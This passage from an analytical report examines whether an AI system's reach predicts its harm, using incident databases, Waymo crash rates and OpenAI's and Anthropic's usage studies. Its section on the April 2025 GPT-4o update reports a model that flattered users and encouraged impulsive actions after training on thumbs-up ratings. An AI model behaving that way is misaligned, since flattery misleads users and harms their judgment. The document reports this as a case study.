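Token use is a less reliable guide to the number of people using a system when AI agents carry out many-step tasks with little supervision. Anthropic's filing describes an agent that reads files, moves between applications and completes multi-step work on its own. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced agents that can take on ongoing responsibilities.

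An office manager might tell an agent to check 300 invoices against the company's bank records and email any supplier whose invoice doesn't match. If the agent makes three calls per invoice, that one instruction leads to 900 calls. Röttger and colleagues don't specify whether this counts as one request or 900. If it counts as 900, someone who tries an agent once would meet almost any threshold N, and the rule would no longer serve its purpose of excluding one-time users.

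None of these numbers measures exposure well. The harm would come from the 300 comparisons, each of which could lead to a false accusation or a missed overpayment. The agent might use most of its tokens reading the invoices, and a longer invoice would add tokens without adding danger.

High-stakes uses can also require few tokens. At its September conference, OpenAI announced an API in which a model picks one of several preset options in a fraction of a second. The hypothetical welfare agency could use something similar to approve or reject its 1.5 million claims a year. At 2,000 tokens per claim, that would take 3 billion tokens a year, which Google's API customers use in about six seconds.

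A better measure would count what agents do, such as making payments, sending messages and issuing decisions. The companies that run agents could probably get some of these counts from their logs, though a log entry for a payment may not show what was bought. Token totals would still be useful as a warning. If a model's token use rises much faster than its number of users, the cause may be longer documents or more elaborate answers, but it may also be that more work is happening without anyone watching.

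### Integrations and open-weight models

Nobody has a good count of downstream integrations. An API provider's billing records list customers, but one customer may build fifty products on a model, while another may use it only to write internal memos. Anthropic's filing reports 11,900 customers with more than $100,000 in spending, which shows that many businesses use Claude heavily but not how many products contain it. A customer may also sell its product to other businesses that build it into their own, and the model's developer may never hear of those businesses.

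*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) argues that governments should request specific data on how companies build models into applications and how people use those applications. Developers publish little of this voluntarily. In the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI developers on what they disclose, developers averaged 15% for transparency about their models' downstream impact. In the 2025 edition, the average score across all subjects fell from 58 to 40 out of 100, and use and impact after release were still among the subjects on which companies disclosed least.

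Use of open-weight models is the hardest to count. OpenAI can record ChatGPT requests because they go through its servers, but when someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, no request reaches the developer. Download counts don't show how many people use a model, because a hospital network may download it once and serve thousands of staff, while a programmer's testing software may download it again every night.

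Röttger and colleagues' scheme would cover some use of open-weight models. A company that hosts these models for the public, such as Replicate, would have to report its users if it had enough of them, and so would a large employer that runs a model for its own staff. Individuals who run a model only for themselves would not, because tracking them would be impractical and Röttger and colleagues doubt there are enough of them to matter for a threshold in the millions. They may well be right about the totals, but a person who wants to misuse a model unnoticed has good reason to run it privately.

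Officials would also have to decide when a modified copy is still the same model. Developers often download an open-weight model, train it further and publish the result under a new name. If each of 500 modified copies has 20,000 users, officials could count 10 million users for the original model or almost none, depending on whether they include the copies.

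## What incident databases show about widely used systems

Testing whether reach predicts harm requires counts of harms as well as users. The largest public counts come from databases of AI incidents, which editors and software compile mostly from news reports. These databases are good evidence of the kinds of harm that AI systems cause, but much weaker evidence of which systems cause the most.

### How the databases collect cases

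The nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020 and accepts submissions from anyone. Human editors review each submission, and every incident is backed by at least one published report. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. An allegation in a lawsuit therefore qualifies, as does a self-driving car running a red light without hitting anyone.

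The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses software to collect news stories in many languages and sort events with AI-written labels. It covers incidents, in which harm occurred, and hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm. In early December 2026, the hazards included a Swiss regulator's warning about cyberattacks and Elon Musk's remarks in interviews that AI might wipe out humanity.

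The MIT AI Risk Repository's AI Incident Tracker takes all its cases from the AI Incident Database and classifies them with a language model. According to *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), the model first summarizes an incident and assigns it a cause and a type of risk. It then rates the severity of each harm from the summary alone, because commentary in the original reports had led to mistakes. In spot checks, about 20% of incidents received a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. The MIT AI Risk Repository now reports that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other.

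| Database | Cases in late 2026 | Recent counts | Who selects the cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Incident numbers up to 1828 | 233 incidents in 2024, 362 in 2025 | Human editors |
| OECD monitor | About 19,565, including hazards | 435 incidents in January 2026 | Software |
| MIT tracker | Same cases as the AI Incident Database | Same | Human editors |

The yearly and monthly counts come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on both databases. The AI Incident Database recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022, and the yearly count rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025. Editors keep finding older cases, so the figures for past years change.

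Part of the growth reflects where editors look. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), a quarterly review by one of the database's editors, covers 148 incidents added between May and July 2026. At least 15 of them concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. After noticing reports of fake videos around Kosovo's election, Atherton searched local news for earlier cases that foreign media had missed. Ranking countries by that quarter's additions would wrongly suggest that Kosovo was a world center of AI harm. A company's count can jump in the same way if an editor spends a month on old lawsuits against it.

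The OECD's software depends on what newspapers print rather than on one editor's interests. According to OECD figures, its incident total rose from about 18,935 around November 10 to 19,565 in early December, or roughly 200 a week. The OECD says incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but that share would also fall if newspapers ran more stories about AI companies' stock prices while the harm stayed the same.

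### Who gets hurt in 499 incidents

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of generative AI incidents. They combined two hand-reviewed collections, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, and kept the 499 incidents in which generative AI was at fault. They left out the OECD monitor because software selects its cases and its definition of an incident is broader.

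Two researchers practiced on a random tenth of the cases, coded the rest separately and then settled every disagreement. For each incident they recorded who was harmed, up to two kinds of harm, and every failure that contributed. Where a report didn't show whether harm had occurred, they assumed it had. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, they assumed the decision was wrong.

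| Where the failure arose | Incidents | Share of the 499 | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | 301 | 60% | Malicious use (198) |
| Development and testing | 118 | 24% | Hallucination, or false statements presented as fact (56) |
| Design | 112 | 22% | Problematic collection or use of data (86) |
| Release | 9 | 2% | Uses the developer had not anticipated (6) |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some incidents involved several failures. When a lawyer files a brief with invented cases, for instance, the model has hallucinated and the lawyer has failed to check them.

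Most of the incidents harmed people who had not used the system. The largest category, harm to people's autonomy, consisted mostly of impersonation, such as fake videos of executives that tricked their companies into sending money. In all but one of these cases, the victim was not the user. Hallucination was the most common cause of harm to users.

Scams are a serious problem for user counts as a measure of harm, because the users are the criminals rather than the victims. In September 2026, prosecutors in Taipei indicted 57 people over a romance scam that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 victims. A count of direct users would include at most a few dozen of the people involved. Often nobody can count the users either. Where Li and colleagues could identify the tool behind fake nude images, it was built on an open-source model such as Stable Diffusion, which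 people can run on their own computers.

An earlier analysis of 639 incidents found the opposite pattern. Most of its cases harmed the person using the system, and most weren't malicious. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI, since the earlier analysis covered AI of all kinds. That is plausible, but the earlier researchers' use of language models to classify the cases may also have contributed.

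Both analyses also depend on what gets reported. Li and colleagues warn that deepfakes may be overrepresented because they make sensational stories, while employees often hide their use of AI at work. Harms that build up slowly, such as weaker critical thinking, rarely appear because both databases define an incident as a single event. These omissions matter here because slow harms and small everyday mistakes are the most likely to grow with the number of users. Malicious use contributed to about 40% of the 499 incidents, but its share of all harm could be much smaller.

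### The companies and the number of people affected

OpenAI appears more often than any other developer in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*. It accounts for 14% of incidents and Meta for 10%, counting only incidents since 2015 that involve one of the ten most-reported developers. OpenAI's incident count rose steeply in 2023, after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Both companies have very large audiences, which is consistent with reach predicting harm. But the developer is unknown in almost half of all reported incidents, often because nobody can tell which tool made a fake video. Deployers, the people or organizations that put a system to use, can be just as hard to identify when they are anonymous scammers.

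Companies with similar reach can also have very different incident counts. Atherton's review for May to July 2026 groups 11 incidents under chatbots and personal risks such as self-harm and violence. At least eight involve ChatGPT or one of its models, and at most one involves Google's Gemini. ChatGPT has more users than Gemini, but far fewer than eight times as many. People may confide in ChatGPT more often, or journalists and lawyers may look for ChatGPT cases first. The editors also added older chatbot cases that quarter, so the group isn't a fair sample of recent harm.

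The tracker also sorts incidents by the number of people harmed or exposed to risk, with cutoffs at 1,000 and one million. The number of high-severity incidents that exposed more than a million people rose sharply in 2024, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository. Malicious actors caused a growing number of the medium- and high-severity incidents that harmed more than 1,000 people.

These figures count affected people, so they are more relevant to harm than user counts. But they describe incidents rather than systems, and a system with very few users can cause an incident that exposes a million people, as when one person makes a fake video and a social network spreads it. Exposure also doesn't always mean harm, since most people who see a fake investment advertisement don't send any money.

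### The missing denominator

A count of incidents can't show how dangerous a system is unless we also know how often people use it. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, calls this the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. If reported harms double in a year, systems may be failing more often, but people may also be reporting or detecting more of the failures, or using AI twice as much. In terms of the earlier formula:

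Reported incidents = exposure × harm rate × share of harms reported

The number of incidents in the AI Incident Database rose 55% between 2024 and 2025, which is consistent with AI becoming either safer or more dangerous. If AI use doubled over the same period and the share of harms reported stayed the same, harm per use fell by about 22%. If use doubled but the share reported halved, harm per use rose by 55%.

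*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model with more users may accumulate more failures without being any less reliable. Robotaxis are the main exception to this problem because regulators can divide crashes by miles driven.

Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants. That figure measures adoption, but nobody collects data on the relevant exposure, which is the number of hiring decisions that AI influences.

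Medicine has better records but no agreed unit for counting AI use. Santoro lists three candidates: each output a model produces, each decision in which a clinician responds to an AI recommendation, and each patient encounter in which an AI system is active. If a hospital has 10 harmful events in a year with 200,000 outputs, 5,000 decisions and 1,000 encounters, its harm rate is 0.005%, 0.2% or 1%, depending on the unit. None of these rates would show whether the AI caused the harm, which requires a comparison with similar patients treated without it.

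In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to correct for the missing data by adjusting incident counts for reporting delays, use and media attention, much as health agencies adjust incomplete disease figures. They had no usage data for deepfakes, so they used GitHub stars for eight popular deepfake programs, halving each star's weight every two years. Stars are a poor measure of use, but little else was available.

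Abraham and colleagues could check their method on self-driving cars because California requires companies that test them to report collisions and miles driven. The AI Incident Database held only 75 self-driving incidents for the 128 months to February 2025, with none in 57% of those months, and the average reporting delay was 170 days. The researchers concluded that statistical models alone can't determine risk from such data, and they recommend that expert panels use the models to judge whether a type of harm is rare, expanding or routine. Such a judgment could help a regulator decide which harms to investigate first, but it wouldn't show which of two companies has the safer product.

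### Famous products and repeated failures

Reporters are more likely to cover a failure if readers have heard of the product. Stanford HAI describes the AI Incident Database as skewed toward English-language media and high-visibility incidents. For example, if one chatbot has 100 million users, another has a million, and each harms one user in 10,000, the first harms 10,000 people and the second 100. If newspapers cover 1% of the first chatbot's harms and 0.1% of the second's, the database will contain about 100 incidents for the first and probably none for the second.

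The larger chatbot has 100 times as many users and does 100 times as much harm, but it generates 1,000 times as many reports. Fitting the earlier power curve to these reports would give an exponent of 1.5 instead of the true exponent of 1, making harm appear to grow much faster than reach.

Openness, like fame, can make a company more prominent in incident databases. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalog of failures by AI agents, warns that companies with mature disclosure programs become more visible in its records. A company that publishes its mistakes can therefore look worse than one that hides them.

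Another bias makes widely used systems look safer than they are. Paeth and colleagues point out that a popular language model can harm thousands of people in nearly the same way even if its error rate is low. Newspapers may cover the first lawyer who files invented citations, and perhaps the fiftieth, but not the ten-thousandth. The database's editors have proposed grouping near-identical cases as variants of one incident, which keeps the collection manageable but hides how often the failure happens.

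Incident databases also count every incident equally, whatever its size. One entry covers Google's earthquake alert system for Android phones, which reportedly failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people in 2023. Another covers a name-reading system that skipped graduates at a community college in Arizona.

Which bias is stronger probably depends on the harm. A suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT will often make the news, while one involving an obscure companion app may not, so the databases probably exaggerate the danger of famous products when the harm is rare and shocking. They probably understate it for small, frequent mistakes, because almost none of those make the news.

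### Testing users against incidents

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. It is a report on insurance for AI agents, and its lead author works for an AI insurance company. The researchers tracked the ratio between an index of incidents involving frontier AI and an index of its use over time. Each index combines several data series, so they also checked how the result changed when they left out one or two. They found that use had risen substantially faster than incidents.

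If that is right, harm grows more slowly than reach, as it does for British cyclists. But the ratio would also fall if reporters and editors failed to keep up with the growth in use. The test is also little help to a regulator choosing between systems, because it tracks the whole industry over time, whereas a user threshold is based on the assumption that, at any given moment, systems with more users are more dangerous.

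No published study seems to have compared users and harms system by system. One could work as follows:

1. Draw a few hundred AI systems, obscure ones included, from app stores, government purchasing records and business software catalogs.
2. Obtain each system's direct users, affected persons and number of uses for the same 12 months, in confidence if necessary.
3. Collect harms from at least two sources that don't depend on the press, such as consumer complaints and surveys of affected people.
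4. Have reviewers rate the severity of each harm without knowing which product was involved.
5. Fit the power curve to the results, separately for each type of system.

The exponent would show how quickly harm grows with reach, and the scatter around the curve would show how often a threshold would misclassify a system. Many small systems would have no recorded harms, so the researchers would need a statistical model that can handle zeros.

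Two sources would also let researchers estimate how many harms both had missed. Suppose a complaints office records 60 harms from a product, a survey finds 40, and 12 appear in both. The survey caught 12 of the office's 60, or 20%. If the sources are independent, the survey's 40 harms are also about 20% of the total, which would be around 200. The researchers could then check what share of those 200 had appeared in the news. Doing this for famous and obscure products would measure fame bias directly. The sources may not be independent, since people who complain may also be more willing to answer surveys. In that case the overlap would be too large and the estimated total too low.

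Other industries have estimates of the share of incidents that get reported. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a study that estimated that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft in the United States get reported. No one could give a similar figure for any type of AI harm whose reporting relies on news coverage.

### What mandatory reporting would add

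Laws that require companies to report incidents could make incident databases less dependent on newspapers. In July 2025, Wei and Heim found that only China and the European Union had adopted such rules for general-purpose AI. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of fundamental rights. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report separately to the European Commission's AI Office.

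According to Santoro, the Act's incident-reporting provisions were due to take effect in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk systems, so companies may not be filing many of these reports yet.

Whether a system counts as high-risk depends mainly on its purpose, so the rule would cover the welfare agency's program even though it has only 300 users. But the rule would miss most of the incidents now in the databases. The MIT AI Risk Repository classifies 26% of the AI Incident Database's cases as high-risk under the Act, and 5% as involving uses that the Act prohibits. Much of the rest consists of deepfake scams, which the criminals running them won't report.

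The American state laws cover far fewer events. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). These laws should improve the record of rare disasters, but they will add almost no data on wrong medical advice, unfair hiring or fraud.

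Mandatory reports also won't include the usage figures needed to calculate incident rates unless regulators ask for them. Santoro found that neither the EU's rules nor the reporting framework the OECD is developing had solved this problem. The simplest remedy would be for companies to report, alongside their incidents, how many people used the system and how many decisions or conversations it handled over the same period. Twelve serious incidents in 40,000 conversations would be a rate 1,000 times higher than twelve in 40 million.

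Companies may still report too little if they expect a fine for every admission. Wei and Heim note that few reporting systems work both for punishing companies and for learning from their mistakes, because the two goals call for different designs. The US Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary programs for pilots, mechanics, air traffic controllers and others to report safety problems. An AI equivalent would have to take reports from claimants, patients and job applicants too, since they often know about harms that the developer never sees.

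## Harm rates where use can be counted: robotaxis and chatbots

Robotaxi companies must report their crashes to the US government, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, also publishes how many miles its cars drive. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Dividing crashes by miles gives a harm rate, which nobody can yet calculate for a chatbot.

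Waymo's cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the whole distance, that is about 182 injury crashes, compared with the roughly 1,023 expected at the human rate. Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone were 95% less frequent. These figures include every such crash in which a Waymo car made contact, whoever caused it.

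### How Waymo made the comparison

Waymo took data on its own crashes from the reports that companies file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). For human drivers, it used police crash records and official mileage estimates from the same counties, leaving out freeways.

Waymo then raised the human injury rate to include crashes not reported to the police, which NHTSA estimates are about 32% of injury crashes. It also weighted the human rate toward the neighborhoods where its cars drive most, since dense city streets have more crashes than suburbs.

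The adjustment for unreported crashes favors Waymo, but without it the human rate would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower. Crashes are more common late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for time of day because the mileage data for human drivers give only annual averages. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a lower crash rate doesn't prove that the cars drive as well as a careful person would.

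Waymo's staff did this analysis, and the company has an interest in the result, so an outside check is valuable. The staff have published their method in academic journals, and anyone can download the data.

### An outside check

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American auto insurers, published *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger started with 977 incidents that robotaxi companies had reported between July 2021 and December 2024. They removed those that weren't real crashes, happened off public roads or occurred while a person was driving, which left 736.

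Many of the 736 crashes were scrapes that a human driver would never report. The researchers read the description of each robotaxi crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police, instead of estimating how many human crashes were missing from police records. They kept 159, including 64 involving Waymo cars with no human driver. Waymo had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers.

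| | Waymo's analysis | IIHS analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Through June 2026 | July 2021 to December 2024 |
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
| Waymo injury crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Human injury crashes per million miles | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Difference | 82% lower | 81% lower |

The two analyses give very different crash rates for human drivers. In San Francisco, Waymo's adjusted human rate is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. But Waymo's analysis also counts more Waymo crashes, and the overall gap between Waymo and human drivers is nearly the same in both. That agreement is good evidence that the gap is real, although a regulator who took Waymo's crash rate from one analysis and the human rate from the other would get a badly wrong answer.

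Empty cars explain part of the difference in injuries. Robotaxis drive without passengers between trips, and in 31 of the 64 crashes nobody was in the Waymo car. About 81% of those crashes damaged only property, compared with 55% of the crashes with riders on board. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were also 82% rarer.

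A national association of insurers says its members need credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of claims before they can price automated miles differently from human-driven ones, according to *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026).

### The largest fleet has the most crashes

Waymo was involved in 488 of the 736 crashes that IIHS examined, and its share has grown since. By mid-June 2026, companies had reported a total of 2,009 crashes for Waymo, 139 for Amazon's Zoox and 18 for Tesla's robotaxis in Austin, according to ClubAlfa's *Waymo, Zoox and Tesla crash data*. A regulator who judged the companies by these counts would consider Waymo more than 100 times as dangerous as Tesla.

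The rates show the opposite. Electrek, a trade publication, estimated that Tesla's robotaxis crashed at nearly ten times the rate of human drivers, even though each car carried a person whose job was to prevent crashes. The estimate is rough because only Waymo publishes full mileage figures, and robotaxi companies report minor bumps that human drivers don't. But even if Tesla's crash rate were much lower than estimated, it would still be higher than Waymo's.

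Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors owned, is another example. In 2023 its driverless cars had 38 crashes serious enough to report to the police, while Waymo's had 16. That October, Cruise stopped driverless operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Cruise's crash total over the whole period was still far below Waymo's, mostly because Waymo kept operating.

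Comparing Waymo with itself over time separates the effect of reach from that of safety. Between 2023 and 2024, its driverless crashes of this kind rose from 16 to 47, but the rate fell from 1.75 to 1.18 per million miles. These figures imply that its mileage grew about 4.4-fold, from about 9 million to about 40 million, while crashes grew 2.9-fold. In the power curve used earlier, this growth gives an exponent of about 0.73, close to the top of the range for British cyclists. With only 16 crashes in the first year, the true exponent could easily be 1 or 0.5.

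In more recent data, growth in Waymo's injury crashes looks closer to proportional to miles driven. Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers at about 170 million, 220 million and 271 million miles. For the cumulative figure to have stayed at 82%, the injury crash rate over the latest 50 million miles must have been roughly 80% to 85% below the human rate. Reach is a good predictor of Waymo's total injury crashes over this period because the rate barely changed.

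Waymo's total differs from the harm it adds, because robotaxis replace some human driving. If every Waymo mile replaced a human-driven mile, another 100 million miles would lead to 67 injury crashes and prevent 377 that human drivers would have had, so wider use would reduce total harm. But robotaxis also add traffic, since they drive around empty and some of their passengers would otherwise have walked. At Waymo's rates, total injury crashes would increase only if it took more than about 5.6 robotaxi miles to replace each human-driven mile.

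### Faults that every car shares

Injury rates can miss a dangerous fault that hasn't hurt anyone yet. Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo recalled its entire fleet of 4,488 cars in November 2026 because some had driven into closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Cars had entered closed lanes 11 times, according to Hale (2026) in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*. Waymo had no final fix for the freeway fault and kept its cars off freeways.

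Days earlier, California had barred the cars from its freeways and called them an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Three of the cars had driven into construction zones near Burlingame, and another had tried to get past a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic. Waymo said the closed-lane fault had caused no collisions or injuries.

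A regulator can't use the 82% figure to assess this fault, because Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways and counts only crashes. Eleven entries without a collision aren't very reassuring either, because even if one entry in ten ended in a collision, there would be a 31% chance of seeing none in 11.

The number of cars in a recall doesn't measure danger. Every Waymo car runs similar software, so a fault that appears in 11 cases can require changes to all 4,488 vehicles.

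A company can in principle repair a shared fault everywhere at once, but the repair may not work. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reported a recall earlier in 2026, after some cars drove past ramp-closure signs. Waymo had also updated its software after cars drove past stopped school buses, and said the update had reached every car by November 17, 2025. Yet most of the school bus incidents in federal records happened after that date, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the update had worked.

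Deaths are also too rare to measure well. Human drivers in the IIHS data had about one fatal crash per 45 million miles, so they would have had about six over the distance Waymo has covered. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to report a separate comparison for fatalities. A few hundred million miles can show that a fleet causes fewer injuries and still leave the rate of its worst accidents uncertain.

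### What OpenAI measured in ChatGPT

Chatbot companies know how many people use their products, but they rarely learn what happens to those people afterward. The closest thing to a harm rate from ordinary use comes from OpenAI's work. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT's active users show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. It also estimates that about 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

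OpenAI published these estimates as percentages of weekly users. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) combined the suicide figure with the company's count of more than 800 million weekly users. With exactly 800 million users, the estimates come to 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning. Some people belong to more than one group, so the numbers can't be added together.

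If the percentages had stayed the same as OpenAI's weekly users grew to 1.2 billion, the groups would have grown to 840,000 and 1.8 million. These figures are extrapolations from 2025, and OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially as its definitions, methods and users' behavior changed.

The weekly figure does not give a yearly one, because the 1.2 million people could be largely the same from week to week or largely different. If nobody appeared twice, the yearly total would be about 62 million.

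Detection errors add more uncertainty. OpenAI compares its task to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. The table gives two hypothetical cases in which software flags about 560,000 of 800 million users, or 0.07%.

| | Fewer people at risk | More people at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Users who really have the condition | 400,000 | 800,000 |
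| Share of them the software detects | 80% | 60% |
| Share of other users it wrongly flags | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Correctly flagged | 320,000 | 480,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | About 240,000 | About 80,000 |
| Total flagged | About 560,000 | About 560,000 |

Twice as many people need help in one case as in the other, though the published percentage would be the same. OpenAI didn't say how far it had corrected its estimates for such errors.

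### Why signs of distress are not harms

Even a perfect count of distressed users wouldn't measure the harm ChatGPT causes. Many of them were suicidal or psychotic before they opened it, and talking to it may have helped some. Similarly, the number of suicidal people who call a crisis hotline doesn't measure the harm the hotline does.

Suppose that, without ChatGPT, 1% of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning, or 12,000 people, would have needed hospital treatment within a month. The number might be 11,000 if ChatGPT helps on balance and 13,000 if it makes things worse. The rate OpenAI publishes would be 0.15% in both cases.

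To estimate a harm rate for chatbots, researchers would need a benchmark for what happens without the product, as Waymo's analysis has. They would have to follow similar people who do and don't use a chatbot and compare outcomes such as hospital admissions. The groups would need to be similar because people in distress may be more likely to seek out a chatbot, which could skew the comparison. A randomized trial would solve that problem, but it would need a very large number of participants because severe outcomes are so rare. Health records could provide larger samples if companies and hospitals found a way to link them to chatbot use while protecting patients' privacy.

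OpenAI came closer to publishing a product failure rate when it estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut the share of responses that fell short of its standards by about 65% in conversations about suicide and self-harm. It didn't give the share itself. In more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about these subjects, 91% of the updated model's responses met OpenAI's standards, up from 77%, but OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* notes that such error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. The clinicians who judged responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

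If the 65% reduction is accurate and has lasted, the user base would have to almost triple before the number of poor responses returned to its earlier level. With the actual growth from 800 million to 1.2 billion, the number would have fallen by almost half, assuming that each user has as many such conversations as before. A regulator who measured danger by user count alone would have seen a 50% increase.

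### Measurements from conversations and experiments

Anthropic measured a different kind of risk, that of a chatbot undermining a person's judgment. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to rate about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. For example, Claude might confirm a user's unfounded suspicion, or write a message to a partner that the user sends unchanged. Roughly one conversation in 1,300 had the potential to severely distort beliefs, one in 2,100 to severely distort values, and one in 6,000 to severely distort actions.

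At those rates, 10 million conversations would include about 7,700 with a severe potential to distort beliefs. The researchers rated only this potential, and in most cases they couldn't tell what the person did afterward. Their rates are also per conversation, while OpenAI's are per person, so the two companies' figures can't be meaningfully compared.

The rates were much higher in conversations about relationships and other personal matters than in technical work. The problem also became more common over the year that Sharma and colleagues studied, so a forecast based only on growth in use would have been too low.

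Experiments can help separate the effects of a chatbot from the problems people bring to it. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a joint study by MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voice styles, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable.

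Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so heavy use may have made people lonely, or lonely people may have used it more. To settle the question, researchers would have to assign the amount of use at random, for example by paying some heavy users to cut back. If heavy use causes harm, total harm would depend on how hours are distributed among users. A million people who spend three hours a day with a chatbot could suffer more harm in total than 10 million who spend ten minutes, although reach is ten times greater in the second case.

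### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in the widely used ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update on April 28. According to OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The cause was a training reward OpenAI had added based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another reward that had kept flattery in check. The new version did well in automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it before the full release seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery that could block a release, and it released the new version.

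ChatGPT grew from about 500 million weekly users at the time to 800 million by October, or roughly 2% a week, so its reach probably rose by about 1% over those four days. If the share of conversations in which it endorsed a reckless decision had risen from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000, the number of such conversations would have risen about tenfold, and user growth would have explained almost none of the increase. The true rates are unknown because OpenAI didn't publish them.

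Reach determined how many people encountered the new behavior, as it does with any shared fault. A regulator could reasonably use reach to decide which companies must test updates most carefully before release, but it would need test results or samples of conversations to find out whether an update had gone wrong.

Popularity may raise some harm rates. The people who tried the flattering version liked it, and Sharma and colleagues found that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to undermine their judgment. A chatbot company that trains its product to please people could gain users while its product becomes more harmful per conversation. This is less of a risk for robotaxi companies, since passengers notice a crash and regulators can take the cars off the road.

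At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a regulator could reasonably forecast about 40 injury crashes in Waymo's next 60 million miles, as long as the software and the streets stayed much the same. A forecast of harm from ChatGPT, made on April 24, 2025 from its user count and past behavior, would have been out of date the next day, when OpenAI updated the model.

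## Downstream integrations and shared failures

When a developer changes an AI model, the change can affect other companies' products as well as the developer's own. A recruiting software company might rent a model through an API, write instructions for rating résumés, and sell the resulting product to 400 employers. Someone who applies to one of those employers depends on the model's developer, a cloud company and the recruiting software company, but has probably heard only of the employer.

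Because renting a model costs far less than training one, thousands of firms send their requests to the same few models, and many also connect to those models with the same free software. A failure at any shared point can reach all of them, though not always in the same way:

| Failure | How it reaches the 400 employers | Who notices | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | The model stops answering | Everyone, within minutes | The developer restores service, or the software company switches models |
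| Faulty update | Every employer gets the new version's mistakes | Perhaps nobody, if the ratings still look plausible | A corrected version |
| Bias | The same kinds of applicants get low ratings everywhere | Hardly anyone, because each employer sees only its own applicants | Retraining, or a model without the bias |
| Security hole | Malicious code in a shared component runs on each company's computers | Often nobody until a thief uses the stolen data | Removing the code and replacing every stolen password |

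### The LiteLLM attack

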